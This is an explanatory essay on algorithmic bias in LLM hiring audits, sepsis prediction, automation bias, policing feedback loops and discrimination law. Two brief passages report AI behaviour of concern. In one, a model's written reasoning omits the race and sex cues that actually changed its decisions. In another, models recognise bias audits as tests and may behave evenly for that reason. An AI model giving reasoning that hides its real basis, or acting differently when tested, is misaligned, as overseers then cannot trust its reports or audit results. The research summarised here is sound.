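Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions, each written in two dialects with the same content. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 31 percentage points. They were also 77 points less likely to call its tone professional.

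Of the 19 models, 16 rated intelligence lower, with an average gap of 18 points. That rating cannot be defended as an accurate report of how many employers react to dialect, as the judgement of tone might be.

In otherwise identical biographies, Black names raised the rate of "hireable" answers by an average of 3 percentage points and Arab names by 8. Yet 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected bias in hiring by name, which is the bias auditors can most easily check. The results fit this explanation, but the study examined only finished models and could not test what fine-tuning had changed.

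In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) measured dialect bias and tried to reduce it by fine-tuning. They had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, one version in African American English and one in standard English, on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was larger when a model rated both versions together than separately, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to give the African American English version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap for several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared two.

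### Position bias

A model may also judge an applicant differently because of their position in a list. This is partly due to the transformer's architecture. In most language models, a causal mask lets each position in a text draw information only from itself and earlier positions, because a model learning to predict the next word must not see it in advance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this restriction favours early positions in networks with many layers.

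A simplified example shows why. Imagine a text with four positions, one for each applicant, where every position gives equal weight to all the positions it can see. After one layer, the last position contains a quarter of the information about each applicant. But the second position is now half about the first applicant, and the third position is a third about the first applicant. The second layer averages these mixtures, so applicant j's weight in the last position becomes

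(1/4) × (1/j + … + 1/4)

This gives the four applicants weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, although neither layer preferred anyone.

Real networks also weigh positions by their content and use position encodings, which represent word order. Some encodings favour nearby words, which partly offsets the advantage of early ones. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traces position bias to the mask and the encodings, since the other components process a document the same way wherever it appears.

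The mask alone cannot explain how individual models behave, because some prefer the later option. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, examined 27 runs in which a model repeatedly chose between two texts. The share of choices favouring the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, order decided 40% of the items, meaning that the model chose the same position after the texts were swapped. Training must therefore affect the direction of the bias as well as its size.

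Researchers usually show each pair in both orders and average the results. This cancels the advantage of either position but can hide a real preference. If a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining trials, it will choose machine-written text in only 58% of trials overall.

An employer may ask a model to rank applicants only once, with their names in one order. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank applicants in groups of four, and the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. The effect is small, but a system that always lists applicants alphabetically would keep giving the advantage to the same people. As with the Toronto school pupils, the order of surnames could then put some ethnic groups at a disadvantage.

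### Hiring audits with conflicting results

Researchers test employers for discrimination by sending fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names reduced the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with 14 language models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements.

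GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues think changes in fine-tuning caused the reversal. That is plausible, but the panel had only one model from 2023, and the later models also differed from it in their training text and size.

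Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction in salary estimates. They made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both roles, by 1% to 2.8%.

However, these versions differed in more than sex. A man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager", so part of the gap could be a reasonable response to those descriptions. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three of the four models still gave the male version a higher estimate in the role of recruiter, but only one did in the role of expert. Where this effect was detectable, it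 accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

The two audits can both be right. A model could invite women to interviews slightly more often and still suggest lower salaries for them, perhaps because its training text reflects existing differences in pay.

The wording of a job advertisement can also bias how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on advertisements that varied in wording. Assertive wording lowered the models' scores for women, and language that implied some people were unwelcome lowered scores for non-White candidates. But the main cause of the bias was an explicit label stating the candidate's demographic group. The effect may be weaker with real applications, which seldom contain such labels.

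Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no effect of names in newer models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The overall hiring results rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out larger effects.

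### Instructions and realistic context

An employer who finds a bias can try telling the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as in earlier studies.

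The gaps returned when the researchers made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. All such gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

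The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases did not explain the gaps' direction. Asking the models to reason before deciding eliminated the racial gap in this setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

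Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal activity instead of the prompt. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and White people to find a direction u that distinguishes them, and replaced v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' averages are 3 and 1, then b is 2, and every text ends up at 2. The model can no longer distinguish the groups along that direction. The researchers did the same for sex.

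This edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the candidate's college was the only hint of their race, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race was causing the gaps. The edit reduced scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer who uses a closed model over the internet can't apply it.

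These results limit what one can conclude from Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of newer models, which used minimal prompts much like the simple ones with which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias. The audit did not test whether the newer models remain even-handed when the prompt includes a real company's details.

### A preference for machine-written text

Language models may also favour people who use language models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two products, two academic papers or two films. Both descriptions in each pair were of the same item, but a person had written one and a model the other. Human assistants judged some of the same pairs without knowing which descriptions a model had written.

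| Item | Writer of the machine text | Humans who chose the machine text | Models that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The comparison with humans matters because the machine text might simply have been better. But only 13 human assistants took part, six for each type of item, so the human figures are rough. The difference for products is too large for such a small sample to explain easily, but the differences for papers and films are less certain.

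In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that nobody told the models who had written each text, so their preference need not come from recognising AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) responded to doubts about the human texts by pointing out that experts had written most of the product descriptions and abstracts. This makes poor human writing a less likely explanation for the preference, but does not answer the objection about recognition.

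Żatuchin's reanalysis supports Yu on that point. If models recognised and favoured their own writing, each should choose its own text more often than the other models chose it. After allowing for differences between writers and between judges, the average excess was only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The models seem instead to share a preference for machine-written prose. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. If predictability is the cause, the preference may begin with next-word training.

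In hiring, this preference could disadvantage applicants who write their own CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang had several models rewrite 2,245 CVs written before generative AI was widespread (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025). In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs.

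When Xu and colleagues had models compare CVs they had written with CVs written by other models, DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference. An applicant might therefore get much of the advantage of a machine-written CV from any good model. Telling the judging model to ignore a CV's origin, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference for machine-written over human-written CVs by 17% to 63%.

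### How well the tests predict behaviour in use

A test in which a model compares identical CVs under different names may reveal nothing about how it treats real applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same CV under four names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time, as they did when the versions differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked openly about the purpose of the request, the models identified the racial comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They may have ranked the CVs equally because they recognised a test, or only because the qualifications were the same.

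Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons, in which the candidates also differed in quality. To check whether the disguise worked, they asked the models a multiple-choice question about the purpose of the request. The models classified 70% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests, but also 74% of comparisons with no racial difference. When the question was open-ended, and so no longer suggested the answer, the models described 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests.

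Multiple-choice tests can miss bias that appears when a model does a practical task. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and colleagues that found negligible bias in benchmark answers but pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiations. They also cite work by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed explicit tests still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

Test settings can also exaggerate a difference. Many audits make a model always give its most probable answer, which can turn a tiny difference in probability into opposite answers, like the cut-off that accepted all the men and none of the women. A system that samples its answers according to their probabilities would show only the tiny difference.

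Name-swapping tests can still show whether a model responds to names under the tested conditions. They are a poor guide to its treatment of dialect, as Törnberg's results show, or to its behaviour with a longer prompt. An employer can learn more by running matched applications through its own system, with the instructions, job advertisements and order of applicants it uses in practice. Even that would test only the model's recommendations, which recruiters may not follow.

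## Bias from how a system is used

A tool can pass every test its developers run and still lead to biased decisions once other people use it. They may apply it to people or places unlike those in its training data, misunderstand its output, or follow it when they should not. Their decisions can then become training data for the next version.

### When the setting changes

Transfer context bias can arise when a system is used outside its intended setting, even if only the mix of people changes. Suppose a hiring tool is wrong about 5% of experienced applicants and 20% of recent graduates. If 90% of a company's applicants are experienced and the rest are recent graduates, the overall error rate is 6.5%. At a new office where 60% are recent graduates, the overall rate rises to 14%, although the rate for each group is unchanged. The developers could have predicted this by reweighting their old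 test results to match the new mix.

In other cases the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Experience in retail may help at the old office, which sells to shops, but not at the new one, which sells to hospitals. The tool will then overrate former shop workers at the new office. Reweighting the old records can't reveal this, because none of them describe anyone's work at the new office.

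Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* gives the example of moving a healthcare system from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The clinic's patients will almost certainly differ from the hospital's, which makes the system statistically biased. If the system also assumes that the clinic has the hospital's resources, it may allocate care in a morally flawed way.

A change in the base rate changes how likely an output is to be correct, even if the system detects cases equally well everywhere. Suppose an alarm goes off for 60% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. If 7% of patients have the disease, 31% of the alarms are correct, but if only 2% have it, that falls to 11%.

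### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital system. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). Performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model achieved 0.63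 in Michigan.

When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Doctors had often already noticed the sepsis cases it did flag. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of the fall from Epic's figures came from a change in the definition of sepsis. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The 2021 study therefore can't show how much of the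 fall was due to moving the model to a new hospital.

Comparisons between hospitals provide better evidence on that question. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, as Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Across the external validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

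Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using one definition of sepsis throughout. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The model and the definition were the same at every site, so that range must come from differences between the hospitals, their patients or their record-keeping. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92.

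| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC, new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The sites needed very different cut-offs, although each had adjusted the model to its own records. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. If Emory used Michigan's cut-off of 14, it would get more false alarms. At all four sites, staff would need to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

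The study could not show how much of the improvement came from local adjustment, because every site had adjusted the model and Epic had also changed the model type. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version is trained on labels based on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, which may also have helped. An Epic spokesperson quoted by Vaidya, a health technology reporter, said the company advises customers to validate and customise such models locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

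### Misreading an output

Interpretation bias can occur even when a system works as intended. Danks and London describe it as a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. The user may be a person or another machine.

One example is reading regression coefficients as causal effects. A regression gives a variable a non-zero coefficient if it is statistically associated with the target, given the other variables. The variable may be an effect of the target rather than a cause. Suppose 7% of patients have sepsis, and doctors give antibiotics to 80% of those patients and 10% of the rest. Then 37.6% of the patients on antibiotics have sepsis, compared with 1.6% of the others. A regression of sepsis on antibiotics gives a coefficient of 0.36, the difference between the two shares. Someone who read this coefficient as a causal effect would conclude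 that hospitals could prevent sepsis by withholding antibiotics.

The coefficient is good for prediction as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, and Wong, Currey and colleagues think this may have contributed to its poor performance elsewhere.

In another example from Danks and London, a monitoring system decides whom to watch using a "surveillance value" that one of its components calculates for each person. The value could express uncertainty about the person's identity, the probability that they are acting suspiciously, or their resemblance to past offenders in a database. If it expresses uncertainty about identity, a clearer photograph might be enough, but a system that treats it as a probability of wrongdoing will follow people because its cameras recognise them badly. Where face recognition works less well for one ethnic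 group, that group will be watched more, even though the component calculated exactly what its developers intended.

People can also misread a risk score as a conclusion. In the 2021 Michigan study, only 12% of the stays that the sepsis model flagged involved sepsis, so a doctor who treated each alert as a diagnosis would have been wrong about seven times in eight. Doctors would also have been mistaken to assume that no alert meant no sepsis, because 5.4% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis, not much lower than the 6.6% among all stays.

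The second version's scores run from 0 to 100, so they are easy to mistake for percentages. A nurse who moved from Emory to Michigan might also assume that a score of 20 was as reassuring as it had been at Emory, although at Michigan it would be above the cut-off that catches 60% of cases.

### How often people follow biased advice

Many employers and hospitals leave the final decision to a person, partly in the hope that this person will catch the system's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, makes people less likely to catch them.

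Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested this with simulated hiring tools. They analysed 1,526 hiring decisions for 16 occupations, made by 528 people in the United States who were recruited online. In each decision, a participant had four minutes to read the CVs of five men and choose three to interview. Two candidates were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose more candidates from one group than the other.

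Each participant decided first without a tool, then with three tools in random order: one even-handed, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked similar CVs. The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Tool | Recommendations that favoured White candidates | Decisions in which people chose more White candidates |
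|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely in favour of White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely in favour of the other group | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate biases almost exactly and resisted the severe ones only a little. The same people showed no significant preference without a tool or with an unbiased one, so the bias in their choices must have come from the advice.

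The set-up made the advice easy to follow. When four candidates are equally good, accepting a recommendation has no obvious downside, and the tools never recommended the unqualified candidate. Professional recruiters might also resist the advice more, although participants' experience of hiring made no detectable difference. There is some reason to doubt that experts would do much better, because the doctors who reviewed real patients' scores from the health-cost algorithm (described in the section on training data) corrected very little of its racial bias.

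Participants with a low opinion of the tool were still influenced by its bias. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Those who said the advice was unimportant changed their decisions by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when the bias went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily. They cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

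The experiment also tested something close to the bias training that many employers use. Participants took an implicit association test either before or after the hiring task. The test measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status. Among those who took it first, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13% higher.

This is weak evidence that training helps. The order of the tasks had a significant overall effect on how people treated high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The researchers also did not report that taking the test first changed how closely people followed the tool. The test may simply have made people think about race, whatever the tool recommended. People's test scores did not predict their choices.

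### Learning a bias from a machine

In the hiring experiment, people saw the advice before they chose. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 participants in total, on whether a biased system also changes the judgements people make before they see its answer.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups as more sad. When they trained it on correct labels with the same slight bias toward "more sad", the network reproduced the bias without amplifying it. The network therefore amplified the bias in the human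 answers because those answers were inconsistent, which had the same effect as the darkness of the kitchen photographs.

Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also drifted over 300 trials, from 51% "more sad" in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces, so they could not have been copying it.

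In a similar experiment, 50 people saw other people's answers instead and showed no such drift. The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, but people were also influenced by where they thought the answers came from. Those who believed that the network's answers came from a person became less biased than those who knew they came from a network, and human answers produced some bias when the researchers presented them as a machine's.

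Accurate machines can improve people's judgement in the same way. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a set of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points, and working with it raised people's average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. A perfectly accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

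A third experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generator produced a White man 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. Participants looked at six faces and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

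Nobody knows how long these effects last, and the changes in the dot experiment were small compared with the algorithm's own bias. Still, the results weaken the common advice to make up one's own mind before looking at the machine's answer. Participants in the first two experiments always did so, and their own answers became more biased anyway.

Neither research team tested whether warning people about a system's influence would reduce it. Glickman and Sharot think that making people aware of the influence might help, but say this needs to be tested.

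### Feedback loops

When a system's output affects the records it learns from, those records can appear to confirm its mistakes. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Each day, one patrol goes to the district with more records and logs one incident there. The patrol therefore goes to North every day, and after 100 days the records stand at 160 for North and 40 for South.

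North's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%, although every record is true and crime is still equal. If the developers checked the system's daily forecasts of where the next recorded incident would be, they would find all 100 correct, because the forecasts decided where the police looked.

In 2018, Ensign and colleagues analysed a less extreme rule, which sends patrols to each district in proportion to its records. They modelled the records as coloured balls in an urn, which in this example starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black balls for South. Each day the police draw a ball at random, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find an incident, they add another ball of the same colour.

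If every patrol finds an incident, North's expected share after one day is

(0.6 × 61 + 0.4 × 60) / 101 = 0.6

The same holds on every later day, so on average the imbalance neither grows nor shrinks, even though crime is equal. Each urn settles at its own level, usually within about 5 percentage points of 60%. If the urn had started with only three red balls and two black ones, the typical deviation would be about 20 points, so a few chance events early on could determine where the police go for years.

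A small real difference in crime makes the loop eventually send nearly all patrols to one area. Suppose patrols find an incident on 50% of their days in North and 40% in South. If North's share of the balls is p, the expected number of new balls per day is 0.5p for North and 0.4(1 − p) for South. North's share of the new balls is always larger than p, so p moves towards 100%. If patrols were proportional to crime rates, North would get about 56% of them.

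The correction is to ignore some of the incidents from the district that the police visit more. After finding an incident, they add a ball only with a probability equal to the other district's share. The expected additions become

North: p × 0.5 × (1 − p)

South: (1 − p) × 0.4 × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio 5 to 4 and North's share tends towards 56%. With equal crime, 100 new balls would on average bring the counts from 60 and 40 to 110 and 90.

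The correction works only if the police sometimes visit both districts. Under the rule that sent every patrol to North, we could learn nothing about South by adjusting North's records. The bank that never lent to a certain kind of applicant had the same problem. The correction also assumes that patrols record crime the same way everywhere. If officers in North write down minor offences that officers in South ignore, the corrected urn will preserve that difference.

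Actual police records are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true rates of crime. Baumann cites an investigation by Sankin and colleagues that found that PredPol, a crime prediction system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided White ones. A feedback loop that started from biased records would produce this pattern, but so could biased records alone.

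The sepsis model could create a different kind of loop. In the 2026 study, patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient could be recorded as having sepsis and the alert would look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited, because the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

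### The system's bias or the user's error

Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably the user's bias rather than the algorithm's, and that one might call interpretation bias simple user error. They keep both in their list because much of what people call algorithmic bias comes from using a system in a context it is not suited to. They also note that developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context, so a user may have no correct interpretation to look up.

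The sepsis model's failures are hard to attribute to user error. Hospitals bought it to predict sepsis in their patients and used it for that. They could have tested it on their own records first, but Epic knew how it had defined sepsis and how that definition affected the reported accuracy. If Epic meant the model for every US hospital, some of its failures would count as training data bias under Danks and London's own test.

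The participants in the hiring experiment made the final choices, but when nearly everyone errs in the direction of the advice, a designer can predict the error and should count it as part of the system's performance. An employer who treats the recruiter as a safeguard should therefore compare the recruiter's decisions with and without the tool. Testing the tool alone, as in the audits of language models, would miss this effect.

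Limiting a system's scope is the most direct remedy for transfer context bias, but it can leave people without help. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores are unreliable. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at the four sites began within that hour with no blood count available, so the model gave no usable warning for them. The study's accuracy figures also exclude those patients.

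To avoid the loop between alerts and diagnoses, hospitals have to test a model locally before its alerts go live. They can run the model in the background without showing anyone its scores, and compare the scores with what happens to the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Hospitals have to keep monitoring the model afterwards because patients and medical practice change, but by then the records will reflect the alerts.

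Clearer outputs should reduce misreadings. Instead of a score of 14, a screen in Michigan could show that about one in eight patients who reach that score there has sepsis. A screen at Emory would need a different figure. Hospitals can also silence repeated alerts for eight hours, which gives staff fewer to check but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Danks and London suggest that where a known bias can't be removed, the person or machine using the output should not act on it alone. The hiring experiment suggests that people will find this hard without help.

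The best-supported remedy for biased advice is to fix the advice. People chose evenly when the tool's advice was unbiased, and they became more accurate after working with an accurate algorithm, whereas the evidence for training people is weak. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* calls for financial support for impact assessments and for regulation that covers both intentional and unintentional harms. That support could pay for the necessary testing, which small employers can seldom afford.

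These remedies are harder to apply to general-purpose systems. Ferrer and colleagues note that an auditor may not know where or how people will use an algorithm, and that bias in usage is a challenge for any general-purpose AI. Tantalaki and colleagues add that people often start using a system autonomously when its makers meant it only to assist. A language model that can rank job applicants, summarise medical notes and write poems has no single intended setting, so an auditor can't judge a new use by comparing it with the intended one. An employer who gives the model CVs has in effect chosen the setting, and may be the only one able to test it there.

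## When a bias amounts to discrimination

An employer who finds a bias in a hiring tool still has to work out whether the bias is discrimination, meaning wrongful or unlawful disadvantage connected with people's membership of a group. Laws and moral theories differ over the exact test. Under most of them, a system can be biased without discriminating, and it can discriminate while predicting accurately.

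### Biases that wrong nobody

Emory and Grossman imagine two identical dice weighted to land on six. A gambler secretly uses one and wins more often than the other players. A class of students makes the other after their teacher promises them all a higher grade for rolling sixes, by any method they like. The dice have the same statistical bias, but only the gambler cheats anyone. They attribute the difference to purpose, transparency and alignment with legitimate goals.

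The example is easier than most real cases because nobody in the class loses when the die lands on six, whereas a hiring tool always turns some people down. Disclosing a bias doesn't settle whether it is discriminatory, since an employer could openly announce a tool that prefers men.

Ferrer and colleagues consider a harder case, a hiring tool that favours young applicants. In their view, it discriminates only if the context does not justify hiring more young people than old. A theatre casting a teenage role has a justification, but a software company that assumes older people learn slowly probably does not. Both might hire young and old applicants in the same ratio, so we cannot tell from the ratio alone which one discriminates.

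The general test that Lindloff and Siegert (2025) propose in *Defining bias in AI-systems* is whether a system distinguishes between people by criteria irrelevant to the task. They also argue that an unbiased model can be unfair. If developers used data on every child in the world to design a single curriculum, it could still suit a physically disabled boy or a selectively mute girl very badly. Lindloff and Siegert call this discrimination, but their own test does not quite cover it, because the curriculum ignores relevant differences rather than using irrelevant ones.

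### Accurate predictions that discriminate

A distinction can be relevant and still be unlawful. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension of the same monthly amount costs more to provide for a woman. For this reason, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required female employees to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful sex discrimination. The department was right about women as a group, but the law protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

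The ruling is a problem for Emory and Grossman's claim that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. Suppose men draw a pension for 15 years on average and women for 18, and the fund has equal numbers of each. The model the law forbids, which uses sex, predicts 15 years for men and 18 for women, so it has no statistical bias for either sex. The model the law permits, which does not use sex, predicts 16.5 years for everyone, so its predictions are statistically biased, 1.5 years too low for women and 1.5 too high for men.

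Danks and London describe this conflict between legal and statistical standards. Emory and Grossman could defend their claim by counting every difference in outcomes between groups as statistical bias, but then an accurate record of a real difference would also count as biased. Even that definition would not cover a recruiter who rejects one applicant because of her religion but hires many others who share it. Their more modest claim, that correcting a model's statistical errors does not automatically remove discrimination, still holds.

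### The legal tests

US courts recognise two main forms of discrimination, and EU law makes a similar distinction under different names.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Worse treatment because of a protected attribute | Disparate treatment: a decision intentionally disadvantages members of a protected group | Direct discrimination: someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of the attribute |
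| A neutral rule that affects a group more | Disparate impact: a practice that looks neutral has a discriminatory effect | Indirect discrimination: an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage |
| Justification of a neutral rule | A legitimate business purpose, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

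Under American law, discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. The Los Angeles department deliberately charged women more, though it bore them no ill will. Developers who let a hiring tool use applicants' sex therefore risk a claim of disparate treatment. If they remove sex from the data and the tool still disadvantages women through proxies, a claim of disparate impact is more likely.

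*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case under the traditional approach to Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool marks down applicants for career breaks. The applicants must first show a significant statistical disparity and prove that this practice causes it. The company can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, perhaps because people with recent experience do better in the job. The applicants can still win by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative, such as a short work test.

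Such alternatives are sometimes easy to find. With the health-cost algorithm, changing the label alone removed most of the racial disparity in illness. But applicants can seldom test other versions of an employer's tool, so they may be unable to show that a better one exists.

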